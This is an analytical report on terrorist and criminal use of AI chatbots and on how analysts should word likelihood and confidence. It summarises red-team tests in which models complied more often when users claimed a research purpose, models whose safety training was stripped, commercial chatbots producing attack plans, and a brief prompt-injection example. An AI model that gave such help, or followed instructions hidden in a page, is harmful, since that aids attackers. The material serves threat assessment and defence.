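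Sceptics start from the weapons terrorists already choose. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. A group has little reason to abandon methods that work. If a new weapon fails, the group has wasted scarce money and embarrassed itself, and testing the weapon may expose its members to surveillance.

Terrorists adopt technology once other people have made it cheap and familiar. At its height, Islamic State used commercial social media platforms more effectively than most governments did. CSIS expects the same pattern with AI, with groups mostly using commercial and open-source tools and the result being "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

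Other sceptics argue that terrorists favour tools that are cheap, reliable, simple and easy to adapt. Chatbots have many of these qualities, so these scholars accept that terrorists will use them to write and translate propaganda and to research targets. They see this mainly as a gain in efficiency, since much of the information was already public. They find plenty of scenarios but little evidence for more alarming uses, such as automated radicalisation or entirely new weapons. They also point to an earlier false alarm, when political leaders warned for years about terrorist cyberattacks while terrorists turned to knives and vehicles.

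CSIS adds that attackers need more than information. Many attacks fail because the attacker panics, lacks experience or gets the logistics wrong. A chatbot cannot give a group trusted members or years of practice. CSIS therefore expects "lower-level actors" to become modestly more competent, but it does not expect a dramatic rise in sophisticated attacks.

An effect described as "modest" can still be significant. In the worked example, raising the success rate by 2.5 percentage points produced an extra attack every two years. CSIS itself says that small improvements matter where lone attackers are already dangerous.

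The sceptics' claims about the past are well supported. Their claim that many feared uses are hypothetical is less secure, because it depends on how hard anyone has looked for them. It also has less independent support than it appears to have. When CSIS says that speculation about worst cases shapes many claims about AI and terrorism, it is quoting another sceptical article, so the two sources should be counted as a single judgement.

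### What former Boko Haram members described

Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, studied terrorist use of AI by interviewing former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria. The movement has two main factions, one of them affiliated with Islamic State. Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members from both factions, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. She had worked on the movement for almost a decade, and told the reporter in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that getting people to talk about the subject took a lot of trust.

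The former members said both factions had used AI to help with weapons, plan operations, keep their activities secret and review missions afterwards. They named ordinary commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Each faction had its own AI unit. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* quotes a description of a training session where the organisers gathered "the top people in a room" and showed them the software on a projector.

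This is hard to reconcile with the idea that terrorist groups adopt technology slowly. Boko Haram appointed specialists and ran training, so its interest in AI went well beyond a few curious members. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) describes the finding as a move from propaganda to an "organizational capability". The sceptics were still right about how the group would use AI. Some interviewees said it had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, but Juelich writes that its use of AI "remains conventional". Boko Haram applied a cheap, widely available tool to the kind of fighting it was already doing, much as CSIS would have predicted.

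One episode shows why use and uplift need separate evidence. The Islamic State faction wanted its fighters to clear trenches on motorcycles and used AI to copy the jumps from a film. The Decoder reports that 18 fighters died in training and eight made the jump. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a former fighter as saying, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." He may have been right about other tasks, but fighters' confidence in AI is poor evidence that it made them more effective, and in this case that confidence probably helped to get some of them killed. The episode also counts against the sceptics' view that terrorist organisations are cautious and avoid risky experiments.

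The former members interviewed for the study may have exaggerated or misremembered, and 27 people cannot establish how common AI use was across the whole movement. ADF Magazine, a US military publication on African security, describes them as mid-level commanders and technical specialists. Such people were more likely than ordinary fighters to have used AI, so when one of them said "We used it a lot", that may be true only of people like him. Most importantly, the study had no comparison group, so the interviews cannot show how Boko Haram would have fought over the same period without chatbots.

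Small Wars Journal places most of the interviews in 2023 and 2024, but Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, gives summer 2025 and early 2026. Either way, the interviewees had left the group before they spoke to her, so their evidence is about earlier chatbots, which were much less capable than today's.

A Nigerian army commander can use the findings about Boko Haram directly because he is fighting the group. A British police chief can learn from them that a determined group will organise itself around ordinary chatbots. But Boko Haram already had fighters, weapons and places to train. A teenager in Birmingham with the same chatbot has none of these, so the findings are little help in judging what he could do.

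### Plots in Europe and North America

In *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, reviews violent plots in Europe and North America in which someone used generative AI for operational purposes. It excludes cases that involve only propaganda. ICCT counted "at least eleven" such plots since the beginning of 2025, though it also says that it analysed twelve. In one of them, police in Montreal arrested a teenager in late August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. They allege that he used AI in potential planning, but have released few details.

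Eleven or twelve cases are enough to refute the claim that operational use is purely hypothetical, but not to show how much difference AI has made. If there were 40 plots in that period, AI featured in more than a quarter of them, but if there were 400, it featured in about 3%. Even a high share might mean little. Most young plotters presumably own a phone too, which doesn't show that phones caused the plots. A better test would be whether plotters who used AI got further before they failed or were caught than those who didn't.

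The cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because they include only plots that became public. If chat logs help police catch people, plotters who use AI carelessly will be overrepresented. The count may also rise partly because police have learned to examine suspects' chatbot histories. An analyst should find out when forces began doing this routinely before treating an increase as a trend in terrorist use of AI.

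Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit organisation that Hadley runs, has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant" (*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, 2026). The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The count covers violent extremism and mass violence as well as terrorism, which partly explains why it is higher than ICCT's. The death total can overstate AI's role. If a man asks a chatbot one question and later kills ten people with a gun he already owned, all ten deaths can count towards the total even though the chatbot may have made no difference.

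Reuters reported MI5's October 2026 statement about potential attackers who used AI. MI5 knows the suspects and can see plots that never become public, so its statement is good evidence that people with intent are turning to AI for capability, though not that AI helped them. The headline of CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026) presents AI's effect as a current fact, but the article reports a warning that AI "could" supercharge threats. A chief who read only the headline might have wrongly concluded that MI5 had reported a large increase in attackers' capability from AI.

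### What the tests of AI models measured

Researchers can also test capability without waiting for a plot, by sending AI models the kinds of requests a terrorist might send. In a pilot published in July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism did this with 27 leading models and graded almost 2,500 answers. The requests covered 26 of the about 150 types of misuse it had listed. Each request was a single question in English, with no follow-up and no attempt to trick the model.

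About a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. The models fully refused 57% of requests. In another 15% of answers, they began with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content. A study that counted every opening refusal as a success would have missed these answers.

The testers also varied the reason given for the request. Models complied 17% of the time when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the time when the user claimed to be doing research, although the technical content was identical. The higher figure is more relevant to a threat assessment because few terrorists will admit to a harmful purpose. But it also includes help that genuine researchers ought to get, so developers cannot simply aim to reduce it to zero.

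Hadley explains that the testers set a baseline by using an automated search to gather what a competent person could have found in public sources in a comparable time. They then graded the models' answers against it. For requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models produced at least one answer that went beyond this baseline, and nine produced accurate, usable instructions. This is a serious answer to the objection that everything is on the internet anyway, but the testers compared only texts. They did not measure whether a frightened beginner would have understood the better text or carried it out.

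Hadley calls every figure a lower bound because real users can ask again and rephrase. That is reasonable for how readily the models help, but the figures are not a lower bound on harm, which also depends on who is asking and what else they need. The figures also depend on which models were tested. Two of the 27 were versions whose safety training had been removed by third parties, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If each model received the same number of requests and all of that pair's compliant answers counted as usable help, the other 25 models gave usable help about 28% of the time.

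Refusal rates matter more for some kinds of request than for others. Models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons. The low rate for edged weapons is less worrying than it looks, because an attacker needs little help to use a knife. A low refusal rate is most worrying where the information is hard to find and the attacker could not manage without it.

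CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reported that by October, Tech Against Terrorism had tested more than 130 models and found that three in five failed. A model fails if it gives one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scores below 90 out of 100 overall. This failure rate can't be compared directly with July's figure of one third, which was a share of answers rather than models.

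This rule is strict because a single answer is enough to fail a model. Suppose that a model faces 200 requests about mass-casualty subjects and has a 99.5% chance of refusing each one. The chance that it refuses all 200 is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so it would fail 63% of the time. The rule makes sense if one answer could be enough for an attacker, but failing does not show that a model usually helps terrorists. The overall failure rate also depends on how many altered models the testers included. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that every model stripped of its safety filters failed, with the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B falling from 97 points to about three.

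Llama is an open-weight model, which means its developer has published it for anyone to download, run and alter. Hadley agrees with nearly all of the sceptics' reasoning about what terrorists look for in a tool, but says that an open-weight model stripped of its safeguards and run on a private computer fits that description almost perfectly. It is cheap, simple and adaptable, and no company monitors the user or can cut off access.

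This is a good argument that stripped models are available, but there is much less evidence that terrorists have adopted them. Kitson reports that Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 collections of files promoting uncensored models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, but found no evidence that extremist organisations were using them, apart from one extremist chatbot. Ordinary commercial services were enough for Boko Haram. The most capable open-weight models also need far more computing equipment than an individual has at home, though Hadley notes that someone else could run one and sell access. For now, analysts should treat private use of stripped models as within many people's reach, and look for evidence that particular groups want it.

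The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, also tested commercial chatbots. Juelich reports that on 18 November 2026 the office said ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked. This adds official evidence that commercial safeguards fail. As in the other tests, however, the people asking had no intention of attacking anyone, so the results help estimate the success rate in the worked example but not the number of attempts.

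The reports also need checking against one another, because they sometimes misstate each other's findings. ICCT says that a third of the *models* gave helpful answers, but the finding was that a third of the *answers* were helpful. It also says the Boko Haram research shows how easily terrorists can bypass "all guardrails", but ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as writing that users had got around "some safeguards". Neither error undermines ICCT's own review of plots, but an analyst who copied them into a briefing would overstate the threat.

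### When AI is the grievance

So far AI has been a tool for people who already want to attack someone, but it may also give people a reason to attack. Researchers have proposed separating AI's roles as a weapon, an influence on a person's thinking, and a grievance. The distinction is useful because AI mainly adds capability when it is a weapon, and intent when it is an influence or a grievance.

The case of the man who discussed his 2021 plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a chatbot is mostly one of influence. He regarded the chatbot as his girlfriend, and he carried a crossbow, which he did not need AI to use. A chatbot could affect such a person by agreeing with his complaints, calming his doubts or taking him seriously. Hadley argues that such small nudges add up over a long exchange. His organisation's pilot could not detect that effect because every test ended after one answer.

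A test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, came closer. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, actively encouraged violence in seven cases. This is alarming, but because the users were researchers playing a part, the test could not show whether encouragement changes what a person does. CSIS warns against simple assumptions, because most isolated people never become terrorists and exposure to extremist material rarely produces violence by itself. In an individual case, the investigator has to establish what the suspect wanted before the conversations began, which may be impossible if he had told nobody else.

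An attacker with a grievance about AI need not use it. ICCT notes research on how job losses and social isolation might create new grievances, and on the possibility that extremists will target data centres or the heads of AI companies. In an earlier bombing campaign against industrial society, Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", killed three people and injured 23 in the United States between 1978 and 1995.

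In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Prosecutors charged a man who they said had written about the danger AI posed to humanity. Days earlier, someone had fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a new data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Both attacks took very little capability. A police force that judged the danger from AI only by testing chatbots would have had no warning of either.

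The two attacks also suggest different motives. A person who believes that AI will end humanity may go after the people who build it, wherever they live. Someone angry about a data centre may care only about the one planned nearby, and not about AI in general. An analyst who labels both attacks "anti-AI extremism" could warn the wrong people. Anger over job loss would suggest other targets, such as an employer that has replaced its staff. ICCT says that job loss might create grievances, but not that it has already led to attacks.

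The target alone does not establish the motive. Crowds burned driverless taxis in San Francisco in February 2024 and in Los Angeles in June 2025. The Los Angeles fires happened during protests about immigration raids, and an empty car in the street is easy to burn. The attacker in the Las Vegas explosion used ChatGPT and blew up a Tesla, but neither fact shows that AI was his grievance. To establish that, investigators need his own statements or a pattern in the targets he considered.

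Analysts must also avoid treating opposition to AI as a sign that someone may be violent. Suppose a million people in a country strongly oppose AI and ten of them are prepared to attack someone over it. A screening method that picks out nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce about 10,000 names. Fewer than one in a thousand of those people would be dangerous, and the police would have put thousands of peaceful critics under suspicion. Threats against a named person, repeated visits to an executive's home or attempts to get a weapon are much better grounds for an investigation.

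## How analysts state likelihood and confidence

In March 1951, American intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, what odds they had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner was startled, because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him the same question. One had meant about 20%, another about 80%, and the rest something in between.

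Kent wanted analysts to fix the meaning of such words. He and a colleague first attached odds to eleven phrases, then cut the list to five because they decided their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. They reserved "possible" for events that might happen but whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned adding adjectives to it, as in "serious possibility". Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that this gave language a false precision. He conceded their point that readers may miss a word's exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses it.

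### The British and American scales

Kent gave up trying to win agreement on a fixed vocabulary, but Britain and the United States now each have an official one. The British ranges below come from *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for the UK's intelligence analysts. The American ranges come from Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issues to all US intelligence agencies.

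| UK term | UK range | US terms | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | About 55–75% | Likely, probable | 55–80% |
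| Highly likely | About 80–90% | Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% | Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

British and American analysts use "likely" for nearly the same range of probabilities, but their ranges for "unlikely" differ. If the chance of an AI-assisted attack were 42%, a British analyst would call it "a realistic possibility" and an American analyst would call it "unlikely". A minister would probably react differently to the two terms. The British ranges also have gaps between them, so no British term covers exactly 50%.

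*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reproduces NATO's scale, which differs again. "Highly unlikely" means less than 10% at NATO but about 10 to 20% in Britain. A chance of 85% is "likely" at NATO and "highly likely" in Britain. A British officer reading an allied report therefore has to check which scale its author used. In the United States, Directive 203 does not apply to purely law enforcement information, so "likely" in a police department's own report may not correspond to any official range.

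PHIA prefers words to figures because a figure such as 55% would look more precise than the evidence, which is rarely quantitative. "Realistic possibility" is the kind of phrase Kent wanted to ban. Assigning it a range of probabilities removes most of the ambiguity, but the ambiguity returns when someone quotes the phrase without the range.

On the British scale, a judgement described as "likely" has a 25 to 45% chance of turning out wrong. The NCSC used that word in its judgement about AI-enabled attacks on old technology by 2028.

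### Confidence as a separate statement

Analytic confidence is how well founded a judgement is, which is a different matter from how likely the event is. British analysts rate it high, moderate or low. PHIA has them consider the information they have, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also explain where the remaining doubt comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. Here are two invented judgements:

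> Fraudsters in this region will likely use cloned voices against elderly residents more often next year than this year. Our confidence is low because we have reports from only one bank and the software changes every few months.

> This group is unlikely to use drones in an attack in the next six months. Our confidence is high because two informants who do not know each other gave accounts that match what officers found on the group's phones.

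A chief who reads the judgement about voice cloning should ask for reports from more banks before buying anything expensive, because those reports could easily change the judgement. The judgement about drones is less likely to change, but "unlikely" still means a 25 to 35% chance, and high confidence in that figure does not make it smaller. A 30% chance of something important matters a great deal, and Kent worried that a reader who sees "unlikely" will probably think the chance is smaller than the analyst meant.

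A low confidence rating means that new evidence could change an estimate a lot. For example, suppose someone has tossed one coin 1,000 times and got 500 heads, and nobody has ever tossed a second coin, which may be bent in either direction. The best estimate of the chance of heads is 50% for both coins, but ten heads in a row would barely change the estimate for the first and would greatly change it for the second. Judgements about AI will often deserve a low rating even when the sources are good, because last year's evidence of what a model can do may already be out of date.

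ODNI forbids analysts from stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers of "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may confuse the two. The rule has not ended confusion about confidence levels. In 2019, researchers at the US National Intelligence University (NIU) complained that Directive 203 had never defined the levels, that agencies disagreed about the criteria, and that most products seemed to default to "moderate" confidence.

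They also argued that likelihood and confidence depend on many of the same factors and so cannot be fully separated. For example, they called it "nonsensical" for an analyst to say that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and then report low confidence. The criticism is fair, because an analyst with weak evidence should not be 95% sure of an invasion. Calling the invasion "likely" with low confidence makes sense, because that is a much weaker claim.

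### Grading the sources

Confidence depends partly on the sources, which agencies grade separately. In a long-established system that Kent describes, each report carries a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the content, such as A-2 or C-3. The numbers run from 1 to 6: confirmed by independent or reliable sources, probably true, possibly true, doubtful, probably false, and impossible to judge. A report needs both grades because a reliable informant may pass on a rumour and a habitual liar may tell the truth.

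ODNI also has analysts describe a source's access, expertise, motives and possible bias, the age of the information, and any chance of deliberate deception. Suppose an AI company reports that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests. The company has excellent access and expertise but also a commercial motive, and it may have replaced the model since the test. Five news stories repeating the company's report would not raise the grade to 1.

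PHIA also tells analysts to distinguish judgements that rely on available information from those that rely only on assumptions. An analyst assessing AI misuse may assume, for example, that a model which gave researchers good instructions would be equally useful to a criminal. The analyst should state that assumption and work out how much of the judgement would hold without it.

### Multiplying the steps of a scenario

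Suppose that an attack requires three steps. A group has to obtain an AI model without safeguards, the model has to give correct instructions, and the group has to carry them out before the police notice. An analyst judges each step "likely", or 55 to 75% on the British scale. If the steps are independent, the chance that all three happen lies between these two figures:

0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.17, or 17%

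0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.42, or 42%

On the UK's probability yardstick, "likely" means a 55% to 75% chance. If an attack requires three steps, and each is likely once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of the attack is between 17% and 42%. No single term on the yardstick covers that range, which runs from "highly unlikely" through "unlikely" to "a realistic possibility". The attack will probably not happen, even though every step in it is likely. With five such steps, the chance falls to between 5% and 24%.

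As in the earlier example of guards and security equipment, the result would be too low if one factor, such as a skilled recruit, would make all the steps succeed. The analyst can avoid this error by judging how likely each step is if the earlier ones have succeeded.

Scenarios with many steps mislead because each detail makes the attack easier to picture but cannot make it more probable. An attack on a concert hall after 300 synthetic calls about a shopping centre is less probable than an attack after hoax calls of any kind. A list can have a similar effect. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) cites earlier research which found that people judge an event more probable when someone spells out the separate possibilities within it. A briefing that lists eight ways for terrorists to use AI may therefore lead a minister to think such use is more probable,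 without offering new evidence.

Analysts should use numbers when they combine probabilities. *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025) cites earlier studies showing that analysts combine verbal probabilities by guesswork, which makes them less accurate. But not every pair of hedges needs multiplying. Kent pointed out that if "we believe" and "likely" each meant 75%, "we believe it likely" would come to only 56%, and he thought only "likely" should count.

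### A published specimen

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) is a public paper that uses the British terms for AI threats. It examines whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of war between great powers increase the risk of catastrophe as AI advances. For catastrophic terrorism, it defines expected harm as the rate of attempts times the success rate times the severity of a successful attack. It then assesses whether three routes would raise each of these factors. In the table, the rating before the arrow is for the near term and the rating after it is for a future with more advanced AI.

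| Route | More attempts | Higher success rate | Greater severity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists gain skills from conflict zones | Unlikely → unlikely | Likely → highly likely | Unlikely → realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps to plan attacks | Realistic possibility → likely | Realistic possibility → likely | Unlikely → realistic possibility | Moderate |
| AI helps groups to work together | Unlikely → realistic possibility | Unlikely → realistic possibility | Unlikely → realistic possibility | Low |

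The ratings are based on published research, past cases and the authors' reasoning about how AI might change things. For skills from conflict zones, the authors cite drone attacks by Mexican cartels, which rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and reports that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn drone warfare. But they acknowledge that the rise came before the reported infiltration. The skills that have spread so far are human ones, and the authors have not yet seen AI capabilities spread in the same way, so the "highly likely" rating is a projection from human skills to AI capabilities.

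The analysts can draw on real attack plots from 2025, but they have little evidence that AI made those plots more successful. Their confidence about cooperation between groups is low because they have no case in which AI enabled something previously impossible.

Kempkey and colleagues warn that these ratings cover only the direction of a change and not its size, though a reader could easily mistake them for estimates of how much the danger will grow. In the earlier example of 20 attempted attacks a year with a 5% success rate, an increase to 5.1% would add one more successful attack every 50 years, while an increase to 7.5% would add one every two years. An analyst who had called an increase "highly likely" would be right in both cases, but a police chief would need to respond only to the larger increase.

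Every rating also depends on armed groups getting access to sufficiently capable AI, and the authors do not forecast when that will happen. If the chance of access were even, and there were no effect without it, an effect rated "likely" would have an overall chance of about 28 to 38%. The authors also say that advances in AI are the main driver of the planning and cooperation routes, so those ratings are little help in judging how much the conflicts themselves add.

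The section on war between great powers uses "somewhat likely", which is not on the British scale, so the reader cannot tell what range the term covers. The section on loss of control is more careful and leaves the separate factors unrated, because rating them would give false precision.

Planners can use the paper to decide what to look for, such as the first sign that fighters are bringing AI skills home from a war. Its ratings would need a date and a quantity before planners could use it as a forecast.

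### How readers interpret the words

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested whether readers understand the American terms as the directive intends. They showed 924 members of the public sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. When readers saw only the words, their ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32% on average. A link to the official table raised the overlap to only 39%, and fewer than half of the readers offered the link clicked on it. Printing the range in brackets after the word raised the overlap to 66%.

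The 32% figure understates how well readers did. The measure divides the overlap between a reader's range and the official range by the whole span the two cover. A reader who thought "likely" meant 60 to 70% would score only 40%, even though that range lies entirely within the official one of 55 to 80%. Readers' single best estimates fell inside the official range 59% of the time with words alone and 82% of the time with brackets.

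Mandel and Irwin found a similar improvement with NATO's scale. They had 1,202 people in Canada and the United States read a forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or die. Among those who had just seen NATO's full table, about 40% gave a best estimate in the right range when the forecast stated the likelihood only as a word, compared with 69% when it gave the numbers, with or without the word.

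Among readers who saw only words, the median estimate was about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". The mention of "half" of the civilians may have pushed some people towards that answer, but the readers who saw numbers also read the word "half", and far fewer of them answered 50%.

Professionals also interpret likelihood terms in ways that don't fully match the official ranges. Dhami and colleagues found this when they asked 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets to use such terms to judge how likely various people were to belong to an insurgent group. The participants were not native English speakers, and neither are many of the people in allied countries who read British and American assessments.

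An analyst who uses AI to summarise reports may introduce another misreading. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 language models, including GPT-5.5, to put numbers on 11 expressions. The models mostly stayed close to human averages, but they put "possible" at about 51% on average, compared with 37% for people. Even the human average describes few readers, because people tend to take "possible" to mean either almost no chance or almost 50%. The models saw each expression by itself, so the test does not show how they would read it in a full report. But "possible" is on neither official scale, and a summary that turns it into a percentage gives a figure the analyst never chose.

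The easiest remedy is to print the range after the word every time, as in "likely (55–75%)". According to an account published by the CIA, the US Defense Intelligence Agency put percentages into two of its main product lines in January 1976. It later dropped the experiment. A Canadian intelligence unit had more success between 2004 and 2011, when it printed chances out of ten beside the words. Wintle and colleagues report that its analysts resisted at first but got used to the numbers, which also made people pay more attention to the judgements.

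### Overconfidence and structured techniques

Clearly worded estimates can still be inaccurate. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports surveys of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chances that statements about military, economic and political affairs were true. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time. They were similarly overconfident whether they answered in words or numbers.

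These were quick answers to a survey. Finished assessments may be better because they take more time and more people work on them. An earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit found the opposite problem, that analysts were less confident than they should have been.

The officials were also too ready to believe that statements were true. Only 57% of the statements they rated 90% likely were true, so those estimates were 33 percentage points too high. Their 10% estimates were too low by a smaller margin of 22 points, as 32% of those statements were true. With AI threats, the question is usually whether terrorists *will* do something, so a bias towards "yes" exaggerates the danger.

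Structured analytic techniques are set procedures for challenging a judgement before it leaves the team. ODNI requires analysts to consider plausible alternatives, particularly when an improbable event would have serious consequences, but its directive does not prescribe a technique. Three are well known:

- In the analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts list the possible explanations and check each piece of evidence against all of them. Suppose that a control room receives more hoax calls with synthetic voices. Terrorists may be testing its response, teenagers may have found a new app, or staff may have become better at recognising fakes. The increase fits all three explanations and so cannot help to choose between them. If many distant cities saw the same increase in the same week, that would count against a local terrorist group.
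- In devil's advocacy, one person argues against the team's judgement as strongly as possible.
- In a pre-mortem, the team imagines that its judgement has turned out to be wrong and works out how that could have happened.

Each technique addresses a real weakness, but that does not prove it makes judgements more accurate. The correct explanation may be missing from the list of hypotheses. Colleagues can ignore a devil's advocate because they know the person is playing a part. A pre-mortem produces more stories, and a good story can seem more probable than it is. In a fair test of a technique, researchers give analysts the same case, with a known answer, randomly assign them to use the technique or work as usual, and compare the two groups' accuracy. ODNI's directive cites no such results to support its requirement.

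*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* presents experimental evidence that two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence. The paper also recommends that analysts always consider several hypotheses, but bases that advice on the officials' bias towards "yes".

British confidence ratings depend partly on how rigorously analysts examined their information, so a team's rating could rise because it filled in a table of hypotheses. A chief should ask whether filling in the table changed the judgement, and what new evidence would change it now.

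## Criminal misuse in police assessments

Police deal with far more fraud than terrorism, so an analyst who forecasts a rise in AI-assisted fraud can check the forecast a year later against victims' reports, banks' losses and seized equipment. Analysts can rarely check terrorism forecasts this way, because a country may see only a few plots a year.

Reports, losses and seizures can each mislead as measures of crime. If reports of telephone fraud in one region rise from 400 to 600 in a year, fraudsters may have become busier, or a television programme may have persuaded more victims to come forward. A single huge theft can double the year's losses, and seizures depend on how many officers are looking. If all three measures rise together, crime has probably risen too.

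Crime data can confirm that fraud rose as forecast without showing whether the criminals used AI. A woman who sent money to a caller who sounded like her grandson usually can't tell whether software produced the voice, and the form she fills in to report the crime may have no question about AI.

### Crimes with, against and by AI

*A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) describes a classification of AI crime that Hayward and Maas proposed in 2021. In a crime *with* AI, the offender uses AI as a tool, for example to write deceptive messages. In a crime *against* AI, the offender attacks an AI system, perhaps by corrupting its training data. In a crime *by* AI, the system acts as an intermediary in the offence, as when a program bought illegal goods online.

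One case can belong to two categories. If a thief hides instructions in a web page so that a company's AI assistant sends him confidential files, he commits a crime against AI. If he had a chatbot write the instructions, the theft is also a crime with AI.

Crimes by AI are the hardest for police to handle because it may be unclear who the suspect is, or whether there was an offence. Campedelli distinguishes between behaviour that departs from what people expect of a system, behaviour that breaks a rule, and behaviour that breaks the criminal law. Two pricing programs that push up prices together might only depart from what people expect. Nearly all the police evidence so far concerns crimes people commit with AI, and police need a different kind of assessment for an AI agent that acts without a criminal's direction.

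### How Europol assesses crime

Europol publishes its main assessment of organised crime every four years. The *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025) draws on the agency's own data, questionnaires from governments inside and outside the EU, and open sources. Europol also invited private companies to contribute for the first time. The assessment ranks types of crime by current threat, expected future development and impact on society, so a type of crime can rank high partly because Europol expects it to grow. EU governments use the results to choose their joint priorities for the next four years.

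Europol's cybercrime assessment is yearly and narrower. The latest edition, *The evolving threat landscape* (Europol, 2026), was published on 28 April (Riehle, *IOCTA 2026*, 2026) and covers 2025. It draws mainly on intelligence from major investigations that Europol supported, most of it qualitative. This is good evidence of how gangs work but weak evidence of how much crime there is, because it leaves out gangs that nobody investigated. Europol gives no total for losses across the EU.

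Neither description of method includes a probability yardstick, so when Europol writes that a crime is "likely" or "expected" to increase, the reader has no official range of probabilities for the word.

### What police have observed

Both assessments describe fraud as the fastest-growing area of organised crime. In 2025 Europol expected cloned voices, deepfakes and machine-written scripts to make romance scams and fake payment requests more convincing. A year later it reported that criminals were using AI to impersonate bank helpdesks and police officers. Fraud centres were also using voice chatbots to screen victims in bulk, so that human fraudsters could concentrate on the most promising.

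Large-scale fraud does not need AI. Europol describes JuicyFields, an investment scheme in which people paid at least €50 for a cannabis plant they would never see. Victims reported losses of about €645 million, and nothing in Europol's account involves AI. In another case, police arrested seven Latvians who ran a service using about 1,200 devices that held 40,000 SIM cards. Customers had used it to create more than 49 million online accounts, many for fraud.

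Europol says that most online fraud depends on "SIM farms", and that criminals travel to countries with loose rules to buy SIM cards and then transport them. Police might reduce AI-assisted fraud more by intercepting SIM cards than by buying software that detects cloned voices.

AI's role is clear in cases of synthetic child sexual abuse material, because the image itself is the product of the crime. In one Danish-led investigation, police identified 273 suspects and made 25 arrests over a site where subscribers paid for AI-generated material. The case appears in both Europol assessments, so an analyst using both could easily count it twice.

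AI has made the number of new child sexual abuse images a less reliable measure of how much abuse is taking place. A rise in that number usually meant more abuse, but one offender with an image generator can now produce thousands of images, some wholly synthetic and others altered from photographs of real children. Investigators have to work out which images show a child who needs rescuing, and each synthetic image takes time from that search. Police forces should therefore track how long they take to identify victims as well as how many files they seize.

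The clearest figures on extortion come from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American organisation that collects reports of child exploitation. It received 13,842 reports of financial sexual extortion in the first half of 2024 and 23,593 in the first half of 2025, a rise of 70%. AI could be contributing, since some apps turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude that an extortionist can use against a child who never sent a real one. The figures do not separate these cases from those where the child was tricked into sending a real picture.

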